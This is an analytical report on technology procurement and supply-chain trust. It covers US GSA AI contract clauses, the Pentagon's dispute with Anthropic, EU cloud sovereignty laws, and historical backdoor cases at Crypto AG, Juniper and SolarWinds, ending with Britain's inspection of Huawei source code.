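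Nvidia also referred to a letter it had signed with more than 230 other companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The letter defended open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights. The companies argued that closed models are not automatically safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open-weight models help users avoid dependence on a single provider. Many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services or software that run such models, but the argument about dependence is sound because an agency with a copy of the weights can keep running a model after its developer withdraws it, or move it to another host.

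GSA accepted part of this case. Contractors now have to pass terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system. According to Mondaq, they also need not pass down terms that "impose requirements concerning the origin, ownership, jurisdiction, or foreign control" to what the clause calls a "Fully Open Model" or an "Open-LLM Component". FedScoop explains that a fully open model has published architecture, weights, code and data. A model with only its weights published does not qualify.

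This distinction may exist because publishing the code and data lets outsiders examine how the developer made the model. They can search the data for suspicious examples and, with enough computing power, repeat the training. With only the weights, they can run and test the model, but they can't check the developer's account of how it was made. This explains the distinction better than the difficulty of getting a signature from a distant publisher, which is the same for both kinds of model. If this was GSA's reasoning, the clause treats openness as a partial substitute for knowing who controls the developer.

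The substitute is weak in practice because accounts of the clause mention no duty for anyone to inspect the published material. Repeating a large model's training could cost many millions of dollars, and small differences in the calculations can produce different weights even if everyone is honest. White House officials said in August that the government would for now review only closed models for security risks, according to a New York Times report cited by FedScoop. An agency that relies on a model's openness may therefore be relying on volunteers to have inspected the published material.

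The exception also covers only what the contractor must demand from others. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it cancels the contractor's own duty to favour American systems or to disclose changes made for foreign governments. A Chinese model would not become acceptable merely because its developer had published everything.

The missing exception may matter less for open-weight models than it seems. A developer that only publishes weights never handles government data, so the ordinary flow-down rule should not apply to it. The origin terms would matter if the developer also hosted the model for the agency. Nvidia's external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, had asked for roughly this arrangement when he wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

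But a clause that names open-weight models and then leaves them out of an exception may lead contractors to avoid them. Agencies would then depend more on closed models, which they can neither inspect nor move to another host. Fully open models are probably too rare to replace open-weight models soon.

### The designation of Anthropic

Although Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an American company, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use its technology. The Pentagon had demanded permission to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

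Section 3252 of title 10, part of American defence procurement law, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system to spy on or disrupt it. Before the Pentagon excludes a supplier under that section, it must find that doing so is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

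The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not restrict the military's lawful uses of a product. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views on the use of AI. The dispute as reported does not fit the legal definition well. Anthropic had openly told its customer about the limits, so they were not a backdoor. The Pentagon's concern about dependence was legitimate, since a supplier's policies can determine what a buyer can do with a model. But a buyer can address that by negotiating different terms or choosing another supplier, without treating the company as a potential saboteur.

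A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the government's action, and GSA restored Anthropic to its civilian contract schedules on 3 April, according to Capture Corner, an anonymous newsletter for contractors. The injunction applies while the case continues and did not settle whether the designation was lawful. The return to civilian schedules did not oblige the Pentagon to buy from the company.

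GSA's March draft would have prevented similar disputes by contract. It gave the government a licence for any lawful purpose and barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. GSA removed the ban on refusals in June. An agency that disagrees with its supplier can still leave. The portability rules are useful here, because an agency that can export its data in a standard format will find it easier to move to another model if it is ordered without warning to stop using its current one.

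## European rules on cloud sovereignty and supplier dependence

European officials worry that a foreign supplier could stop serving a European customer, either by its own choice or because of its government. They therefore treat dependence on such a supplier as a security problem, even if the supplier is honest and its software has no backdoor. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court.

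Three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the explanatory text of the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). They are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

### How a cloud customer becomes locked in

Lock-in usually builds up gradually. Developers write programs for one cloud's programming interfaces, the commands through which software uses a service. Companies tune models for Amazon's Trainium chips with Amazon's Neuron software, which doesn't run on other makers' chips, just as CUDA ties programs to Nvidia. Many customers also use managed services, where the provider runs a database or training system for them. Customers then need fewer staff, but their engineers may never learn to run the system, and the settings and access rules may not work elsewhere.

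Cloud providers have traditionally charged customers for moving data out. They also offer lower prices or guaranteed supply to customers who reserve GPUs for several years, and these reservations can be a much larger obstacle to switching. At an illustrative five cents per gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000. Reserving 1,000 GPUs for three years at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $52.6 million, so a customer who leaves after one year could still owe $35 million. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider each year.

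Lock-in also makes it harder for a buyer to get permission to inspect the software. Suppose leaving would cost an operator $35 million, and an audit of the provider's source code is worth $5 million to it. The provider can refuse the audit, because the operator would lose more by leaving than by going without it. If leaving cost $1 million, the provider would risk losing the customer by refusing. The same applies to a request for a component list. Buyers therefore have the most bargaining power before they sign, unless a law makes switching cheaper or many buyers set the same conditions together, both of which European governments are trying.

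### The right to switch providers

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits how long switching cloud providers can take and how much providers can charge for it. A cloud contract may require no more than two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the switch. A provider that shows this is technically unfeasible can take up to seven months. Providers may currently charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing, including for data transfer.

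Companies that rent out basic computing and storage must also help the customer get comparable results from the new provider. Other cloud services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a machine-readable format.

In the example above, the Data Act would remove the $50,000 transfer fee but not necessarily the $35 million, because providers may still set penalties for ending a contract early. The Act also doesn't make programs written for one company's chips run on another's. The European Commission concedes that the Act does nothing to bring more European providers into the market.

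Competition law may add further duties. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). Gatekeepers must follow extra rules on fair competition.

### France's ownership limits

SecNumCloud, a certificate for cloud providers from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, limits non-European ownership. Since version 3.2 (March 2022), a certified provider must have its head office in the EU. A single non-European shareholder may hold at most 24% of the provider, and all non-European shareholders together at most 39%. Customer data must stay in the EU, and non-European suppliers must have no technical access to it. The certificate is voluntary for providers, but a 2024 French law requires state bodies to protect particularly sensitive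 data from foreign authorities when they use private clouds, which gives them a strong reason to choose certified providers.

These limits apply to the company, not the origin of its software. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, received the certificate in December 2025 for a cloud based on Google's technology. Google would find it hard to comply with an American order to hand over data, because S3NS runs the servers. But if Google had to stop sending updates, the service would gradually become less secure.

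### Scoring a cloud's sovereignty

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) covers software and hardware as well as ownership. The Commission wrote it for a tender to supply cloud services to EU institutions. It isn't a law, though other public buyers may use it. Evaluators rate each bid on eight objectives, from level 0 (exclusive non-EU control) to level 4 (complete EU control, with no critical foreign dependencies). The lowest of the eight levels becomes the bid's overall level, and the buyer rejects bids below its minimum.

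Evaluators then rank the remaining bids with a score. For each objective, they divide the bid's points by the maximum and multiply the result by a weight:

score = Σ (points / maximum points) × weight.

The table applies this to a European-owned data centre that runs American GPUs with closed firmware. The weights are the Commission's, but the marks are invented for illustration.

| Objective | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
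|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (ownership, finance, decision-making) | 15% | 90% | 13.5 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Operational | 15% | 70% | 10.5 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 30% | 6 |
| Technology | 15% | 40% | 6 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | 80% | 4 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **64** |

If an American company owned the same data centre, its scores might fall to 30% for strategy and 20% for law, lowering the total by 15 points to 49. The firmware matters much less, because its "jurisdiction and provenance" is one of five supply-chain factors and would be worth at most 4 points if the five counted equally. That factor is mainly about where the firmware comes from. Open licences and the right to audit software count under technology, as one factor among several.

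The overall level would probably be 2. According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a level 2 service would keep running if it lost access to the underlying technology, but would no longer receive updates or security patches. A GPU cluster would be in roughly this position after an American export ban. Level 3 requires a complete guarantee that operations would continue, and level 4 rules out any dependence on non-EU suppliers. The Commission concedes that level 4 is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware.

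Level 2 was also the minimum in the Commission's own tender, so the data centre could have qualified. The Commission awarded the €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Raconteur's *EU restricts US cloud services plan* reports that the winners included Scaleway, STACKIT and an alliance of Post Telecom and OVHcloud, all European companies.

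The evaluation had 43 questions, 19 of which applied separately to every technical layer, and evaluators looked at suppliers as well as the bidder. They relied on the bidders' own answers, supporting documents and public information, so a high score does not mean that anyone has read the source code. The European Commission found that checking the bidders' declarations took significant effort and wants more standardised evidence in future.

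### The proposed cloud law

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would turn a similar scheme into law for public buyers across the EU. It has its own four levels, numbered 1 to 4. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions. The last column gives the Commission's estimates of how much of the public sector needs each level, as reported in Digital Magazin's *Cloud* and, for level 4, in Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

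| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Main software conditions | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Up-to-date cybersecurity standards | 70% |
| 2 | Allowed, with safeguards against foreign access and shutdown | SBOM; source-code audits of security-relevant foreign components | 20% |
| 3 | Only from countries the Commission approves | As at level 2 | 9% |
| 4 | Not allowed | SBOM; no foreign control over the software's development | 1% |

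At level 1, providers assess themselves. From level 2 up, they must pay for an independent audit, which auditors review every year. The auditor receives the SBOM and access to the source code. A national authority then decides whether to recognise the service, and other member states can object. Buyers see the result in a public register, as Chinese buyers do with the Anke list, but the European criteria and the list of evidence auditors should request are also public.

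Reading the source code does not show whether the running binary was built from it. The annexes require neither a reproducible build nor remote attestation, though auditors may request more evidence than the annexes list.

The annexes don't settle how to treat closed GPU firmware. They cover software but not hardware, and they use the definitions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines software as the part of an electronic system that consists of computer code. On a literal reading, they cover a GPU's firmware but not the chip itself. At levels 2 and 3, auditors who considered the firmware relevant to security would have to see Nvidia's source code. At level 4, a European-owned data centre with Nvidia GPUs would fail, because an American company controls the firmware's development. If auditors instead treated firmware as part of the hardware, the data centre could pass at any level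 without anyone having inspected the firmware.

The literal reading would give European buyers some of the bargaining power that a single customer lacks, since Nvidia's chips could be excluded from many public contracts if it refused. But Nvidia has many other customers, and public buyers could respond to a refusal by using an exception that lets them buy an unrecognised service when no adequate alternative exists or when following the rules would be disproportionately expensive.

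From level 1 upwards, foreign-controlled providers also qualify only if their home country does not require them to report software vulnerabilities to its authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. This seems aimed at China, where a 2021 regulation gives companies two days to report flaws to the industry ministry.

American providers would have more trouble at level 3, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities order companies to hand over data they store abroad. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has indicated that the law makes the stricter levels hard to reach, according to Mondaq.

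The Cloud and AI Development Act is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot presented a draft report on it in November 2026. They fear "label shopping", in which providers look for a lenient country to certify them, and "sovereignty washing", in which providers present a service as sovereign when it is not. They want common standards and accredited auditors, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). A committee is due to vote in mid-March 2027 and the full Parliament in April.

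The draft report would also require private operators in critical sectors, such as energy and health, to assess whether they need a level 2, 3 or 4 cloud. It keeps defence and national security at level 4, while the member states' draft excludes them from the law, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that Virkkunen welcomed constructive progress among national ministers on 1 December. Final adoption is planned for late 2027, and the law would apply a year after it enters into force, so probably not before late 2028.

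### The proposal on high-risk suppliers

Hardware falls under a separate proposal, the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission published on 20 January 2026. It would let the EU identify high-risk suppliers from countries that raise cybersecurity concerns, and require mobile networks to remove those suppliers' equipment. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) would also bar such suppliers from certifying other companies' products. In June, national ministers were still discussing a progress report on the revision, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

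This is a conventional origin rule. Its most likely targets are Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, and it would probably not affect American GPUs. A European cloud could therefore depend heavily on Nvidia's hardware without breaching either proposal, as long as auditors did not count the firmware as software.

### Component lists from every manufacturer

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name (reproduced in Springlex's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures*). The Act applies to manufacturers from any country, so Nvidia, Huawei and a German start-up have the same duties when they sell in the EU.

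The law covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including servers, GPUs and their firmware. It excludes products that other EU safety laws cover, such as cars and medical devices, and products made exclusively for defence or national security. Open-source software that nobody sells is mostly exempt. The law covers cloud services only when they are part of a product, such as when a device needs its maker's remote servers to work. An operator that buys its own GPU servers would therefore benefit more directly than one that rents them.

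Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

The SBOM has to cover only a product's top-level dependencies, the components it uses directly, so a harmful library inside one of those components might not appear. Customers also have no right to see the list. Manufacturers may publish it or share it with them, but must provide it only when market surveillance authorities request it to check compliance. A buyer who wants a copy has to negotiate for it, and a locked-in buyer may not succeed.

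### Cost, protectionism and thin supply

The main objection to the cloud proposal is that Europe has too few suppliers to meet the resulting demand. Public bodies would have at most 12 months to leave a cloud that fell below their required level, and the draft report would shorten this to six. techUK, a British industry group, argues that European providers could not cope and that buyers would have to accept worse technology. It also estimates that Britain would lose around £20 billion over five years if its companies lost access to contracts at levels 3 and 4. techUK represents companies that could lose these contracts, and its estimate assumes that the Commission does not approve Britain for level 3.

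The full cost to European buyers is harder to establish. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the European Commission's impact assessments, asked the Commission to include the costs of migration and of adapting software in its summary of costs and benefits, because they affect the total.

In Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*, Van Lanschot replies that European companies are asking for customers rather than subsidies. Large public contracts could plausibly let them grow over several years, but a ministry with a 12-month deadline needs capacity that already exists.

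Solier rejects the charge of protectionism and says the aim is to let Europe choose, not to close it off. The conditions for approving foreign countries at level 3 only partly support him. Several concern security, such as whether a government can force a provider to cut off service. Others are trade demands that have no bearing on whether a country's providers are safe to use. The country must keep its market open to European clouds and give them equivalent access to its public contracts.

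Others find the proposal too lenient. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* points out that the exception for disproportionate cost could let public bodies stay with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the European contribution would count for only 15 of 120 points in bids for innovative cloud and AI services.

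The shortage of European chips would limit what a strict law could achieve. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) describes the EU as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for advanced chips, including those for AI. A ministry that moves from an American cloud to a European one changes who runs its servers, but the new provider will probably also buy its GPUs from Nvidia.

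## Backdoors in products from trusted suppliers: Crypto AG, Juniper and SolarWinds

The Chinese, American and European rules all treat a supplier's home country or ownership as a sign of whether buyers can trust it. Yet three suppliers that many Western buyers would have put on an approved list shipped products with backdoors: Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments; Juniper Networks, an American firewall maker; and SolarWinds, an American company that sold network-monitoring software to federal agencies.

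### Crypto AG's hidden owners

The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each compiled an internal history of its work with Crypto AG. Journalists obtained both histories, and *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) describes their contents. In 1951 the company's Swedish founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In 1967 the company released an electronic machine whose inner workings came from the NSA, the American codebreaking agency. Three years later the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership through shell companies and bearer shares, which don't record an owner's name.

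An electronic cipher machine scrambles a message with a stream of characters that should look random. An NSA analyst had realised that a circuit could produce a stream that appeared endless and random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. Weaknesses in the algorithms sometimes cut the time needed to break a code from months to seconds. Crypto AG made secure versions of its machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for most others, so finding that one customer's machine was secure was no evidence that another's was. More than 120 countries used the company's equipment. At times in the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

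The weakened algorithms had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", according to the BND history. A laboratory that ran only those tests would therefore have had almost no chance of finding the backdoor, however often it repeated them.

People who could see the design had a much better chance of finding the weaknesses. Two Crypto AG engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, worked out that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original message. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages.

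That same year, a former head of research told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence owned the company and weakened the machines it exported. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, the army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country until 1982. A year later, the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. It had noticed that the circuit didn't match the user documentation, but it then concentrated on the security of Switzerland's own machines and had no staff left to pursue the question.

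The police investigated Crypto AG again after Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the weaknesses and spoke to the press after his release. They interviewed him and 20 other people in 1994, but only two could describe any tampering. They traced the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who owned the company since autumn 1993. It kept this from ministers and used its knowledge of the weak algorithms to read foreign messages, later with American consent.

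The BND sold its share of Crypto AG in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The full story became public only in February 2020. Ownership limits like those in France's cloud certificate would have helped little here, because they work only if the certifier can find out who the owners are.

Suspicion alone rarely made customers leave. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its Crypto AG machines were compromised. The company's scientific adviser, who worked secretly for the intelligence agencies, flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated device from another part of the system, and Argentina kept buying. Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately after the Bühler affair. Many governments never got around to replacing their machines, according to Miller's sources.

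The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they relied on their own cipher technology, according to The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020). This is good evidence for origin rules, since refusing all foreign ciphers protected both countries from a backdoor that Swiss examiners couldn't confirm even when they had a machine to inspect. But it worked because both countries could design strong ciphers themselves, which most of Crypto AG's customers could not. Belonging to the Soviet bloc did not protect a country, since Miller's customer list includes Hungary, Romania and Czechoslovakia.

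GPDel found that Crypto AG had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the equipment and influence its design. The committee concluded that the state should buy encryption only from domestic suppliers, because it has almost no influence over foreign ones. It also wanted the state to have enough in-house expertise to check what it buys.

The second condition was essential, because a rule that only required suppliers to be Swiss would have admitted another Swiss manufacturer that sold insecure devices to the federal government, including its intelligence services, and to two large companies. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) identifies this manufacturer as Omnisec, citing the broadcaster SRF.

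### Juniper's random number generator

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls ran an operating system called ScreenOS and provided virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between places such as a company's offices. The encryption depended on random numbers, and an eavesdropper who could predict those numbers could read the traffic without access to the firewall.

ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed and the American standards institute NIST had approved. Dual EC keeps a secret number *s*, its state. At each step it multiplies *s* by a public constant *Q* to get its output and by another public constant *P* to get the next state. *P* and *Q* are points on an elliptic curve, where multiplication is easy but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it.

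The danger is that whoever chose the constants may know a secret number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. In that case

*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*.

Multiplying an output by *d* therefore gives the next state, from which anyone can calculate every later output. With ordinary numbers, if *Q* is 5 and *P* is 15, then *d* is 3. A state of 7 gives an output of 35 and a next state of 105, which is 3 × 35. Anyone could find *d* in this example by dividing 15 by 5, but on the curve only someone who chose the constants with *d* in mind would know it.

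The real Dual EC generator omits two of the 32 bytes in each output, so an eavesdropper has to try 65,536 possibilities, which is trivial for a computer. Shumow and Ferguson pointed out the problem in 2007. Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS the following year.

In 2013, after leaked NSA documents raised suspicions about Dual EC, NIST advised against using it. Juniper replied that ScreenOS was safe because it used its own *Q* and fed Dual EC's output into an older generator, X9.31, which supplied the final numbers. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered the firmware and found that by default X9.31 never ran. The loop that called it was meant to continue until a counter passed 31, but another part of the program had already set the same counter to 32, so the firewall sent out raw Dual EC output.

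The 2008 release also lengthened a random number that the firewall sent unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper with only 20 bytes would have had to guess the other 12, which have about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values. The researchers knew of no security benefit from going beyond 20 bytes. They installed their own *Q* on a real firewall and decrypted a single VPN session without seeing any other traffic.

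Nobody has shown publicly that Juniper made these changes to weaken its product, or that anyone knew the *d* for its original *Q*. Each change could have been an ordinary mistake or design choice, though it is striking that so many changes useful to an attacker arrived together. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper included Dual EC because the Pentagon, a major customer, insisted on it.

The next change was certainly deliberate. In 2012, according to Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015), an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* with another value, presumably one whose *d* the intruder knew, and so took over an existing weakness. Bloomberg linked the intrusion to a Chinese hacking group. Juniper found the new constant in an internal code review and announced it in December 2015. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues,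 2016), the unauthorised code also included a way to log in remotely as an administrator.

The firewalls had a government certificate throughout. Under FIPS 140-2, an American and Canadian scheme, accredited laboratories test products that encrypt data. Juniper's certificates listed X9.31 as the approved generator and didn't mention Dual EC. Laboratories give a generator's algorithm fixed inputs and compare the outputs with known answers. This can show that the programmers wrote X9.31 correctly, but not that the finished product uses it. ScreenOS also had a FIPS check for repeated output from X9.31, but the check was inside the loop that never ran.

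A self-test for Dual EC was no better protection, because its expected answers were stored in the same firmware as the constant *Q*. When Checkoway and colleagues installed their own *Q*, they changed the answers to match.

### SolarWinds' signed updates

SolarWinds' Orion software monitored networks and servers, so customers often gave it extensive access to their systems. Intruders entered the company's network in September 2019 and tested whether they could insert code into Orion. A version released that October contained their trial changes. In February 2020 they began using the system that built Orion to insert a backdoor into it. Their program waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate, found that the intruders had taken care to avoid build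 errors, which might have alerted the developers.

SolarWinds then signed the altered updates as usual. A code signature proves that a file came from the holder of a signing key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Both were true here, because the intruders had made their change before the signing. Refusing unsigned software therefore did not protect customers from these updates, and those who installed every update promptly were more exposed than those who fell behind.

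SolarWinds distributed the altered versions between March and June 2020 and estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed one. The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks, then contacted a server that the intruders used to choose their targets. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as compromised. SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 100 of its customers were hacked through the backdoor. The United States attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

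FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, discovered the backdoor in December 2020, about nine months after it began circulating. Its staff had noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and they traced the intrusion to Orion. The episode led to the federal purchasing rules on secure development that the White House has since made optional.

### What six controls would have found

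The table applies the same six controls to each product. For Crypto AG's older hardware, "source" means the full circuit design and "rebuild" means making the machine again from that design.

| Control | Crypto AG | Juniper | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Passes, unless the buyer refuses all foreign ciphers | Passes in the United States | Passes in the United States |
| Certificate | Passes the usual statistical tests | Passes; the tests covered X9.31 | Passes, if the laboratory tested a clean version |
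| Signature | Would be genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| SBOM | Names the cipher at best | Might name Dual EC, but not its constants | Lists the altered file as SolarWinds' own |
| Source review | Good chance for a skilled cryptographer | Fair chance | Finds nothing; the stored source was clean |
| Independent rebuild | Matches | Probably matches | Doesn't match |

Source reviews and independent rebuilds detect different attacks. Juniper found the altered constant by reading its code, which suggests that the intruder had changed the source. If so, rebuilding ScreenOS would have reproduced the backdoor. At SolarWinds, a reviewer could have read every stored file without finding anything, but a clean rebuild would have differed from the shipped software.

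A reviewer may have had less than a fair chance of catching the Juniper backdoor. The shared counter was in the product for seven years, and Juniper still told customers in 2013 that X9.31 protected them. The new constant would also have looked unremarkable to someone reading the code for the first time, because long random-looking numbers look much alike. A reviewer who compared successive releases and asked for a reason for every change would have been more likely to catch it.

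SolarWinds customers couldn't have rebuilt the software themselves, because they had neither the source code nor the build tools. The company could have, and after the attack it began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. This makes the same attack much harder, but customers still depend on the company to do the comparison honestly.

An SBOM would have been more useful after the backdoor was discovered than before. An agency with an accurate inventory could then have found its affected Orion servers within minutes. The SBOM's hashes would not have revealed the backdoor earlier, because they would have matched the altered files that SolarWinds itself shipped.

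CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the SolarWinds backdoor. This ordinary precaution would have worked even if nobody had found the backdoor. It wouldn't have helped Juniper's customers, because an eavesdropper only had to record traffic that the Juniper firewall was supposed to send.

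### Do origin rules deter suppliers and allow redress?

Supporters of origin rules can accept all of this and reply that the rules were not meant to find backdoors. A supplier that the buyer's courts can reach has more to lose from planting one, and the buyer can seek compensation or demand evidence if something goes wrong.

Deterrence depends on the chance of discovery as well as the punishment. If a supplier gains *G* from a backdoor, has a chance *q* of being caught, and would then lose *L*, it has a financial reason to stay honest only if *qL* is greater than *G*. The loss must be more than 20 times the gain if the chance of discovery is 5%, but only more than twice the gain if it is 50%. Origin rules can increase *L*, but increasing *q* requires inspection, so the threat of punishment is weak for a closed product that nobody examines.

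Even a large penalty wouldn't have deterred the people behind these backdoors. The CIA wanted Crypto AG for the intelligence it provided and kept it going with government money after its profits disappeared. The intruders at Juniper and SolarWinds were outsiders with no reason to care about the companies' contracts. Fear of liability might have led both companies to better protect their source code and build systems, which is probably the most useful deterrent effect an origin rule could have had here.

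Redress for these backdoors has been poor. In December 2019 Switzerland revoked the general export licences of two of Crypto AG's successor companies, and police later seized almost 400 devices, according to Bundesrat's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss government's reply to the inquiry. Prosecutors then closed the criminal case. They accepted that the exported machines had weaknesses, but found that Swiss intelligence had cooperated lawfully with foreign services since 2002. The government told officials to approve the suspended exports if they met the requirements, according to Swissinfo's *Government calls for swift decision on Crypto export licences*.

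This mainly hurt Crypto International, which had taken over the foreign business in 2018. Its chairman told Miller that he had known nothing about the CIA's involvement. None of it compensated the governments that had bought weakened machines.

American law produced somewhat more after SolarWinds. The company agreed to pay shareholders $26 million to settle a lawsuit, but the settlement did not compensate the agencies and companies that the intruders had spied on. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023. A judge dismissed most of the case the next year, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. The United States also imposed sanctions on Russia, which it could have done wherever the supplier was based.

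The better argument for a domestic supplier is that investigators can get answers. SolarWinds worked with American investigators and published details of how the intruders had altered its builds, which helped other companies protect theirs. A hostile government might have forbidden a supplier under its control to do so. But domestic suppliers aren't always open. Juniper was also American, and Checkoway and colleagues noted, almost three years after its announcement, that it had declined to disclose anything further about the intrusion.

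Buyers are least likely to get redress when the supplier's own government is involved. A foreign ministry that had bought Crypto AG's machines would have had to complain to Switzerland, whose intelligence service had been using the weaknesses in those machines to read foreign messages.

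## Britain's inspection of Huawei's source code

British telecoms companies have used Huawei equipment since the mid-2000s. They would have had little chance of redress in a Chinese court if Beijing had ordered Huawei to tamper with the equipment. In 2010 Britain arranged for engineers to read Huawei's source code, and the reports on their work are the fullest public record of a state trying to verify a closed product.

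### A laboratory that Huawei owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it under an agreement with the British government. Parliament's intelligence committee reviewed the arrangement in 2012, and the National Security Adviser then recommended an Oversight Board, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*. The Board began work in 2014. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. If they disagreed, GCHQ had the final say.

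The centre's engineers needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

An inspector on the supplier's payroll has a conflict of interest. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major concerns. The audits covered budgets, hiring and reporting, while the NCSC separately reviewed the quality of the technical work. The best evidence of the centre's independence is probably that its findings were so damaging to Huawei.

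The engineers reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. Huawei needed the details to repair its products, but the reports also gave a company subject to Chinese law a list of unrepaired weaknesses in British networks. The centre could delay telling Huawei about flaws of national significance, and did so in 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

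### Matching the binary to the source

Reading source code protects an operator only if its equipment runs a program built from that code. British officials called this match binary equivalence. To test it, engineers in Banbury would build a product from the source code and compare the result with the version Huawei had released from China. The two files could differ as long as the differences were easy to explain, whereas a reproducible build requires files that are identical bit for bit.

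The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because it didn't have all the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei finished sending complete code in 2017, and every new package contained more than the old one. The inspectors had worked from incomplete source code for about seven years. The Board's reports don't accuse Huawei of hiding anything in particular, but the inspectors couldn't have found a backdoor in the missing code.

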